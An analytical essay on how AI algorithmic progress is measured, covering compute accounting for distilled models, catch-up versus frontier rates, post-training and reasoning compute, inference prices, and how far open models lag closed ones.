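A distilled model's compute has three parts: training the student, generating the teacher's predictions or written answers, and training the teacher. An estimate can include only the first part, the first two, or the first two plus a share of the third. This choice greatly affects the estimate for Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured.

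Nvidia started from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters and had been trained on 8 trillion tokens. The researchers ran 1,024 text samples through it, ranked the parts of the network by how strongly they responded, and removed the weakest. They retrained the resulting 8-billion-parameter model on 94 billion tokens to match the original's probabilities. Then they pruned that model to 4.2 billion parameters and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, again with the 15-billion-parameter model as teacher.

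The teacher only makes predictions, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual six.

student's retraining: 6 × (4.19 × 10⁹) × (9.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

teacher's predictions: 2 × (1.56 × 10¹⁰) × (9.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

teacher's pre-training: 6 × (1.56 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The teacher is almost four times the student's size, so running it to generate predictions took more compute than retraining the student. The intermediate 8-billion-parameter model took another 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, including the teacher's predictions for it.

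Nvidia claims a 40-fold saving in training tokens by comparing the 94 billion with the 3.8 trillion it had used for an older 8-billion-parameter model. Training a 4.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. The table compares this figure with the total from each way of counting.

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Compared with training from scratch |
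|---|---|---|
| Student only | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 40× less |
| Plus the teacher's predictions | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 18× less |
| Plus the intermediate 8B model | 1.3 × 10²² | 7× less |
| Plus a third of the teacher's pre-training | 2.6 × 10²³ | 2.7× more |
| Plus all of the teacher's pre-training | 7.6 × 10²³ | 8× more |

The 50-fold fall in compute counts only the student. Including the teacher's predictions and the intermediate model reduces the fall to about tenfold. If a third of the teacher's pre-training is also included, compute doubles instead of falling. That one-third share comes from dividing the teacher's pre-training equally among the 15-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models. The saving disappears once Minitron 4B's share of the teacher's pre-training exceeds about 11%.

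Whether to include the teacher's pre-training depends on whether the teacher would have existed anyway. Nvidia wanted models in all three sizes. For the whole family, Muralidharan and colleagues calculate a saving of 1.8×, based on the compute each model needs per training step:

(4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2) / (4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40) ≈ 1.8

The 1.80× saving leaves out the compute used for the teacher's predictions, but including it lowers the saving only to 1.77×. Distillation therefore still saves compute when all the compute for the family is counted, but the saving is far smaller than 40× because most of the compute goes into the largest model, which has no teacher.

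A further experiment tested whether distillation still helps when the compute for the teacher's predictions is counted. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens scored 24% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A pruned model retrained without a teacher on the same amount of text scored about 25%. The pruned model scored 38% when retrained with a teacher on 100 billion tokens. Muralidharan and colleagues call these runs equal in compute, but their per-step figures suggest that the distilled run used about 1.5 times as much. The conclusion that distillation helps still holds, because a model trained from scratch on 400 billion tokens used more compute than the distilled one and scored only 26%.

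Nvidia later used the same approach on a newer design. According to *Minitron-SSM* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter parent was trained on 15 trillion tokens and its 4-billion-parameter student on 0.38 trillion. By the usual formula, training the student took about one-eightieth of the parent's compute.

The teacher contributes much less compute when it only writes a small set of answers. With 37 billion active parameters, R1 needs about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write the 4 billion tokens used to fine-tune its students. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter student on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much. Including the compute for generating the answers would barely change the student's total, whereas including R1's own training, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would more than double it.

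For a company that can already use a strong teacher, the estimate should count only the compute used to train the student and generate the teacher's predictions. A company without access to a strong teacher would have to train one first, so its estimate should also include the teacher's full training.

### Whether to exclude distilled models

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in the final training run. Extra compute from a teacher, or from generating large amounts of synthetic data, could distort that relationship.

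Scher included distilled models when measuring catch-up and sees no principled reason to exclude them, because developers will by default use existing models to train new ones and even to help with the research. He allows for exceptions where companies restrict access, citing a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude.

Scher's choice makes sense for predicting when a follower with access to strong models will match a given capability. It works less well for measuring how much recipes improved, because a better teacher can raise the student's score even if nothing else about the recipe changes.

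Including distilled models again lowered Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the capability frontier only from about 6× to 5× a year. Even that small drop may not be real, because their rounded inputs, a yearly gain of 0.3 units and a k of 0.1625, give e^(0.3 / 0.1625), or about 6.3×. The uncertainty is also far larger than the drop, since their interval for the yearly gain is 0 to 0.5 units, which corresponds to anything from no progress to about 22× a year.

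The result is weak evidence of how distillation affects catch-up. If students rarely surpass their teachers, few distilled models will be among the most capable, so including them should barely change a rate based on the capability frontier. The rates for the models with the best recipes are more relevant. These rose from 8× to 9× with one estimate of k and stayed the same with the other two.

Undisclosed distillation weakens both comparisons. Suppose ten small models were all distilled, but only four of their developers said so. Excluding those four leaves six distilled models in the supposedly undistilled data. If one of the six holds the record for low compute, the rates with and without the known cases could be almost identical even if distillation accounted for most of the progress. Synthetic data creates the same problem, and Ho and colleagues were unsure how much of it should disqualify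 a model.

### Distillation by competitors

In early 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates that MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens; Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion. He thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

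He still doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese companies' post-training performance. Outputs from a stronger model sometimes make a student model worse, and finding out which ones help takes research. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate its own attempts, so training on another model's answers cannot replace it.

Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for companies that cannot get enough chips. If we assume Claude used 100 billion parameters per token, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The tokens are valuable because of the much larger amount of compute and research that went into Claude.

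Epoch AI guesses that a developer with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute could use distillation to narrow the gap several-fold but not close it. The evidence for broad abilities is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. But the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

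A several-fold gain would noticeably change the measured rates. Over one year, a one-time saving of 2.7× would raise Ho and colleagues' frontier rate of 6× to the 16× median that Scher found for catch-up.

The gap between leaders and followers has not closed. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and that none has held the lead in that time. It also reports that open models have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. A ceiling on distillation could explain these lags, but so could followers having less compute.

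A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models built through unauthorized distillation do not match the original's full performance, though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that such models are no longer consistently inferior and cited the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. Strength in one area is compatible with the memorandum's claim about full performance, but it counts against assuming that a distilled model cannot surpass the original at any skill.

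### Restrictions on teachers

Companies can limit what followers learn from their models. The interfaces to leading closed models do not reveal the full probabilities the models assign to each possible next token, so competitors have to rely on written answers or use the model as a grader, which Anthropic says DeepSeek did. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Terms of service have long prohibited training competing models on the outputs. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible as long as companies sell access to their best models.

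Policy debates link these restrictions to export controls on chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes distillation as one way Chinese developers can work around those controls, alongside smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely.

The restrictions also affect the catch-up rate. If leading companies kept their best models private, followers would have weaker teacher models and might need more compute to reach the same level. The measured rate would then fall even if no one's training methods had become worse.

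Open models complicate this because they can pass abilities on to companies that are not allowed to train on closed models' outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly learn from American closed models without permission, and Western companies then lawfully learn from the Chinese open models. Its example is Inkling, a Western model whose developer could legally learn from Moonshot's Kimi. For a model at the end of such a chain, counting only the student's training compute leaves out every earlier teacher. Including a share of the teachers' compute would require figures from several companies, some of which may not know their models were used as teachers.

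## Post-training, inference compute and price

The usual compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the teacher's compute. For many recent models, the figure also leaves out post-training, which now takes a much larger share of the work than it once did. Post-training adjusts the parameters of a copy of the pre-trained base model, so the base model itself and its pre-training loss stay the same.

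Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond like chosen examples, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeed. A base model that solves a certain kind of equation 20 times in 100 might solve it 70 times in 100 after this training. Raschka describes pre-training as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting it use that knowledge.

Reinforcement learning may teach models new abilities, or it may mostly make existing ones more reliable. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), asks whether the gains would soon run out if it mostly improves reliability. In Alibaba's experiment with a small Qwen3 model, reinforcement learning raised the model's score with one try per problem but not the share of problems it could solve within 64 tries, which weakly supports the reliability explanation.

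### GPT-4o and o3

Three OpenAI models show how much post-training can add to base models of about equal strength. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists each model's pretraining loss and score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
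| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. On Epoch AI's own version of the index, o3 scores 147. OpenAI may have built o3 on a newer base model, GPT-4.1, but since the losses are nearly equal, a stronger base probably does not explain most of the gain. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

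Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how much more compute it would take to raise the score by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a larger pre-training run and scored 10 points higher. OpenAI hasn't published either model's compute, so the estimate depends on how much larger the run was. If it used ten times GPT-4o's compute, 22 points correspond to about 160×. If it used three times as much, they correspond to about 11×. Both estimates are too low if part of GPT-4.5's improvement came from a better training recipe, because the extra compute then added fewer than 10 points.

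Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss record that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. A rate of algorithmic progress based on loss would miss nearly all of that progress, while a rate based on benchmark scores would include it but usually not count the compute used for post-training.

### Leaving out the compute

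Suppose a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the pre-training compute, and the old model had almost no post-training. If the new model's post-training took a fraction r of its pre-training compute, the real saving is

10 / (1 + r)

| Post-training compute, relative to pre-training | Saving with pre-training alone | Saving with both counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10× | 9.1× |
| 20% | 10× | 8.3× |
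| 100% | 10× | 5× |
| 400% | 10× | 2× |

Leaving out post-training compute distorts a yearly rate only while the fraction it adds to a model's compute is changing. If post-training adds 20% to the compute of both models being compared, both compute figures are too low by the same proportion and their ratio is correct. If the fraction rises from 1% to 100% in one year, a measured rate of 10× a year is really about 5×. If the same rise takes two years, the true rate is about 7× a year.

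Leaving out post-training compute also inflates estimates of frontier progress. If a company doubles its total compute by adding reinforcement learning and the estimate counts only pre-training, the whole improvement looks like algorithmic progress.

### From a tenth of pre-training to parity

For models released up to 2025, the omission was probably small. Scher believed post-training took less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in his data, but named Grok 4 as an exception. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg thought it most likely that the early reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

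Figures from Greenblatt at Redwood Research suggest a faster rise. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1. Greenblatt guesses that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training, which would put o1's at about a tenth of that. If GPT-4o's pre-training was about the same size as GPT-4's, o1's share is under Ho and Berg's 20% limit, but o3's is far above it. Part of the disagreement may come from units, because Greenblatt counts chip time, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so it performs fewer FLOP in the same chip time.

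Companies then moved further toward post-training. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pre-training by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 but quietly retired the model, while developers turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's lower total compute to OpenAI scaling up post-training on a smaller model. In a discussion of *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commenter judged that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pre-training in Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. These are outsiders' estimates, since the companies have not published a breakdown.

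*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. If that figure covers both pre-training and post-training, the total for each of these models was less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If compute had grown 5× a year from GPT-4's level, the largest runs would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2026.

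The top score on Epoch AI's index rose 36 points, from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which allows a rough check on frontier progress. If Fable 5 is one of the models McCandlish meant, compute grew at most fivefold over that period. Fivefold growth accounts for 7 or 15 of the 36 points, depending on which of the two GPT-4.5 conversions above is used. The remaining points would correspond to algorithmic progress of about 8× or 2× a year, respectively. Both estimates include the effect of letting models write more before they answer, and both would be higher if compute grew less than fivefold.

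### Ho and Berg's tenfold gain

Ho and Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, read off the compute at o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The ratio was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two mathematics tests and other pairs of models gave ratios of the same order, so Ho and Berg estimated the gain at roughly 10×.

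They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The loss figures Anthropic released in December 2026 fit that assumption, since they are nearly the same for both models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI's researchers could attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. On a logarithmic scale, half of a 10× gain is about 3.2×. The two effects are not fully separated, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Turning it on multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20, making answers about 20 to 60 times as long as the older model's.

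The fitted curve probably understates the gain. Newer GPT models had better recipes as well as more compute, and the curve attributes the improvement from both to compute. It therefore underestimates how much extra compute GPT-4o would need to match o1. The gain also depends on the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond.

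Ho and Berg looked at a wider range of benchmarks and found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. It raised scores on most of the others by more than five percentage points. Reasoning hardly helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken, but it helped much more with mathematics, probably because a program can check the answers and so provide a clear training signal. Most benchmarks have easily checked answers, so their average gain probably overstates the gain in ordinary work.

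In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says reinforcement learning and reasoning are among the changes that "are not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A reader objected that they can be quantified by measuring how much smaller a model with post-training can be than an equally good model without it. This comparison works for abilities that a larger base model would also have. But the same reader noted that reinforcement learning had made possible advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If no amount of pre-training would have produced those abilities, there is no finite compute factor to report. Ho and Berg allow for a milder version of this problem, in which there may be too little text for a pre-training run as large as some of their factors imply.

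### One-time gains and yearly rates

Ho and Berg's 10× is the effect of one innovation, not an annual rate. If pre-training recipes improve 3× a year and a 10× gain arrives in the same year, the total for that year is 30×. Spread over three years, the same gain raises the rate from 3× to about 6.5× a year. Recent estimates could disagree partly because they cover different numbers of months before and after reasoning models appeared.

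Older post-training methods also brought large one-time gains. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated the gains from individual methods in 2023, and Epoch AI summarizes them as usually 5× to 30×. These figures predate reasoning models and are mainly of historical interest. Multiplying them together would be a mistake, since two methods may fix the same weakness and each may help only on certain tasks.

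The main estimate Epoch AI found for the yearly rate of progress from post-training alone was an informal 3× in Anthropic's safety policy, which gave no reasoning for it. In May 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the rate for all algorithmic progress together at 4.5× a year over the previous two years. He started from an older, loss-based estimate of 3× a year and raised it because reinforcement learning and better data improve useful abilities without necessarily reducing loss. He suspected that progress measured by loss had recently fallen somewhat below 3× a year as companies turned their attention to post-training.

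Greenblatt estimated 4.5× by judging recent gains by eye and said he was sympathetic to much higher numbers. He expected compute to grow 3.5× a year, which would make effective compute grow about 16× a year. Ho's best guess, in the essay that lists the older estimates, counts all training compute and is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Greenblatt's estimate is well inside that interval, and neither claims enough precision for the difference to mean much.

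A one-time gain can look like a lasting acceleration while companies are still scaling it up. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the recent speed-up in the length of tasks AI can complete came from reinforcement learning rapidly catching up with pre-training. If the speed-up ended once reinforcement learning had caught up, it would bring the longer trend forward by less than a year in total.

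### How reasoning enters both rates

Post-training methods tend to raise the frontier first. OpenAI's o1 set a new standard in 2024, and competitors adopted the same approach over the following months. nostalgebraist's comparison of companies fits this order, since progress sped up at OpenAI in 2024 and similarly at Anthropic in late 2025. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model well before its speed-up, so a company may adopt a method well before getting its full benefit.

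Reasoning raises the catch-up rate mainly at capability levels that some model first reached without it. GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model, was the first model in Scher's data to score 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. A later developer could use reasoning to reach the same score with a smaller training run. If a reasoning model was the first to reach a level, its training compute already reflects the method, so later developers save no further compute by copying it.

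Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 50 on that index with reasoning and 41 without it, so only the reasoning version passes the threshold of 45, even though the training compute is the same. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so part of the catch-up he measured in 2025 probably came from developers adopting reasoning for the first time. That part should fade once both the new records and the records they replace come from reasoning models.

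Some post-training gains may stay at the frontier because they depend on scale. Epoch AI considers it plausible that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. Distillation partly offsets this by transferring gains from larger models to smaller ones. Private practice environments for reinforcement learning also slow the spread of these gains, because a follower that copies a published training method still has to build or buy its own environments.

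Greenblatt thinks it is unnatural to call environments algorithmic progress when large numbers of people build them by hand. A company can get more of them by spending money, much as it gets more chips. But a definition of the recipe that includes data counts them, so the frontier rate under that definition partly reflects how much companies spend on them.

The gains are also uneven across abilities. In Epoch AI's study of acceleration, progress sped up on three of the four measures, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task, but the test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Both the frontier rate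 and the catch-up rate could therefore be much lower for abilities that developers have not targeted with reinforcement learning.

### More computation per answer

Training compute used to be a good guide to what an ability cost, because models of similar ability wrote answers of similar length. Reasoning models changed that. The compute for an answer is approximately

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

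Inference means running a trained model. Suppose two models each have 100 billion active parameters and score the same. The first took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and writes 500 tokens per answer. The second took 10²⁴ FLOP and writes 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning.

| | Longer training | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One answer | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Training plus 1,000 answers | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
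| Training plus 100 billion answers | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Measured by training compute alone, the second model is ten times as efficient. It also uses less compute in total until each model has given about 4.7 billion answers. A service answering 100 million questions a day would reach that number in 47 days. After that, the model with the longer training run is more efficient.

Scher left out inference compute because he cares most about catastrophic risks, for which the cost of a single task usually makes little difference. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks at an average of about $24 per success. Many malicious groups could afford that, so the risk depends on whether a model can do the task at all. In the example above, 1,000 answers take two millionths of the compute used for the training run, so someone who needs only that many can ignore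 inference compute.

The critic who had questioned Scher's other results objected that catch-up progress is supposed to track what people pay for a given benefit. Training compute was a proxy for that cost only while all models used similar amounts of inference compute. The critic accepted that cost would hardly matter for a task that was both cheap and catastrophically dangerous, but thought models were still far from that point. Until then, the critic preferred to look at the hardest economically useful tasks, where the cost of running a model does matter.

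Scher's choice suits questions about who could train a model with a dangerous ability, while the critic's suits questions about how cheaply people can use an ability. Neither argument justifies counting a shift from training to inference as a reduction in total compute. The $24 figure is a single example, and a long task that takes many attempts can cost far more.

### What a price includes

Prices offer a way to include inference, but they measure a third quantity, separate from catch-up and frontier progress. For one benchmark result,

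price per result = tokens written × price per token

price per token ≈ 2 × active parameters × cost per operation × markup

The cost per operation falls when chips get cheaper or engineers use them better. The markup, which is what the seller charges relative to that cost, falls when competition increases. Only some of these changes come from a better training recipe.

Scher measured price per token with the same method he used for training compute, recording the cheapest model so far at each score on the Artificial Analysis index. Prices fell by a weighted mean of 82× a year and a median of 37×, with rates ranging from 3.4× at a score of 5 to 970× at a score of 40. Other estimates also vary widely. OpenAI has called 40× a year reasonable, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found 9×, 40× and 900× at three levels of ability.

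Price per token does not account for how many tokens a model uses. If the price per token falls 82-fold while answers become ten times as long, the price of an answer falls only about eightfold. Scher acknowledged that the cost of running the whole set of tests would be a better measure.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues, measures the price of running benchmarks. They combined data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI and found that the price of a given level of performance fell about 5× to 10× a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To reduce the effect of competition, they then looked only at open models, whose prices tend to stay close to cost because any company can offer to run them. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3× a year.

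Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13× a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That 750-fold fall works out to at least 80× a year, much faster than the overall rate.

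| Estimate | Counts longer answers | Includes cheaper hardware | Includes falling markups | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, price per token | No | Yes | Yes | 82× (median 37×) |
| *The Price of Progress*, price per result | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5× – 10× |
| *The Price of Progress*, adjusted | Yes | No | Mostly removed | 3× |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13× |

The 13× figure is best compared with the 5× to 10× range, since both measure the fall in price per result before any adjustment. The later, higher figure could mean that prices have begun to fall faster, but the two studies may also have used different tests and models. The adjusted 3× comes closest to a rate of algorithmic progress, though it still includes improvements in how companies run models, which don't reduce training compute.

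### Byrnes on distillation and price

Byrnes thinks the adjusted 3× is about right and proposes that distillation is the main cause. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes how companies use their largest models to train "mini" versions that are much cheaper to run. When the largest models improve, so do the mini versions, which then reach scores that once required a big model.

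If he is right, falling prices depend on progress at the frontier. To keep improving its small models, a company has to keep training better teacher models, and the price of the small models' tokens may not reflect the full cost of those teachers. A pause in frontier training would eventually slow the fall in prices, even if chips kept getting cheaper and engineers kept finding better ways to run models.

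Byrnes proposes this but has not measured how much distillation contributes. Better training text, designs that use fewer active parameters and longer training of small models could each produce some of the same fall. Comparing price trends for distilled and non-distilled models could test the idea, but undisclosed distillation makes it hard to tell which models are which.

### Cheaper to use at the same training compute

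Scher took the price trends as weak evidence that catch-up in training compute is slower than 20× to 60× a year. The two are related through model size. If developers keep training tokens in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of model size, while compute per answer token grows in proportion to model size. A 20× to 60× fall in training compute would then make each token about 4.5 to 7.7 times cheaper to generate, which is more than the adjusted 3×. If that 3× came entirely from smaller models, with answers of the same length, it would correspond to a 9× fall in training compute.

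But developers often train small models on far more text than this proportion suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. Suppose an old model has 80 billion parameters and a new one has 8 billion, and a better recipe lets the new one reach the same score when trained on ten times as much text as the old one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 80 billion | 8 billion |
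| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute for a 1,000-token answer | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP |
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 |

With the same chips and markup, the price falls tenfold but training compute does not fall, because the developer used the better recipe to make the model smaller. A measurement of catch-up from these two models would show no progress.

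If the old model also served as the teacher and made a prediction for each of the 20 trillion tokens, that would take another 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model's total training compute would then be more than four times the old model's, while its price per token would be a tenth of the old model's. The seller could also halve that price by accepting a smaller profit, without changing the model.

Of the two Qwen models that Scher compared, the newer one took far less compute to train but was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and generated many more tokens.

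## What goes wrong when one rate is used for the other

Using the wrong rate can move a forecast by years. The catch-up rate is needed to estimate how soon a developer with little compute could match today's best model, while the frontier rate is needed to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over the research with no additional chips. Scher, the MIRI researcher, likewise says that catch-up progress affects how capabilities spread and that frontier progress informs predictions about automated research.

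### Closing a hundredfold gap

Suppose a leading company has just trained the best model in the world, and a smaller developer can afford a hundredth of the compute. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years = log₁₀(gap in compute) / log₁₀(yearly factor)

| Yearly factor | 10× gap | 100× gap | 1,000× gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (older estimate, pre-training only) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
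| 6× (frontier estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× (Scher's median for catch-up) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 57× (Scher's weighted mean) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A government that planned around 3× would expect the smaller developer to take more than four years to catch up. At 16×, it would take 20 months. The frontier rate of 6× also overestimates the wait, by almost a year. The 57× figure is a poor basis for a forecast this long because it depends so heavily on one short, steep line. Based on Scher's three longest lines, the wait would be 1.7 to 2.1 years.

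These times assume that the smaller developer's compute stays constant. If it doubled every year, the wait at 16× would fall from 1.7 years to 1.3. They also assume that the developer is as efficient as the record holder, since the catch-up rate is based on whichever model needed the least compute. A developer that needs three times as much compute faces a 300-fold gap, which takes 2.1 years to close.

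How quickly a follower catches up also depends on its access to a stronger model. Suppose training recipes improve 6× a year and a teacher provides a one-time saving of 3.3×, as in the earlier example of distillation. The hundredfold gap then closes in 1.9 years with a teacher and 2.6 without one. The effect of published methods is harder to quantify. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Without such details, followers have to rely on leaks, staff who change employers, or finding the same methods themselves. A catch-up rate measured while developers published freely would be too high for a period of secrecy.

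A budget gap closes somewhat faster than a compute gap because chips get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4× a year. Including that growth, a hundredfold budget gap takes 3.2 years to close if algorithmic progress is 3× a year and 1.5 years if it is 16×.

### Wider access without a smaller lead

A developer that matches today's best model can still trail the leader, because the leader's models improve too. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling training costs. The access effect reduces the investment needed for a given level of performance each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance that a given investment buys each year, which benefits the largest investors as well.

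They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As training becomes more efficient, the large company reaches a new capability first. The smaller company reaches it later and the individual later still, by which time the large company's models are far more capable.

Under the formula C = k × ln F + b, the lead need not shrink. If both developers use the same recipe, b cancels out, and a company with 100 times as much compute is always ahead by k × ln 100. With k at 0.168, that is 0.77 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 17 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. If recipes improved twice as fast, the follower would reach the level of today's best model sooner, but the leader would still be 0.77 units ahead at that point.

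In practice the lead can grow, because the largest companies have increased their spending faster than anyone else. Pilz and colleagues put GPT-3's training cost at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million three years later. The lead can also disappear if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader can barely improve and followers can catch up.

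Whether the lead matters depends on what people use the models for. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a small lead can matter a lot. In computer security, a company with a better model may be able to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour the attacker. Even a very good model for predicting protein structures might not lead to a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. For such a danger, the date attackers reach a fixed level of ability matters more than how far ahead the leaders are.

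### How far behind are open models?

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, show more directly how capabilities spread. Once a developer releases one, other people can run it even if they lack the compute to train it themselves.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, on its capabilities index. It put the lag at four months and 8 points for the period since January 2026. The lag is longer for some abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

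A lag in months can understate how far open models trail the best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured each open model's lag as the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high to the open model's release. GLM-5.2's lag in June was only 3.4 months, because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. Epoch AI's figures show a similar mismatch between a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, which would take about seven months to close at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

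Averages can also leave out the slowest cases. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and compares the dates on which closed and open models first passed them. The analysis excludes thresholds that no open model has reached yet. If open models matched six thresholds after four months each and had still not matched another four after eight months, the average for the six would be four months, but the average for all ten would be at least 5.6 months.

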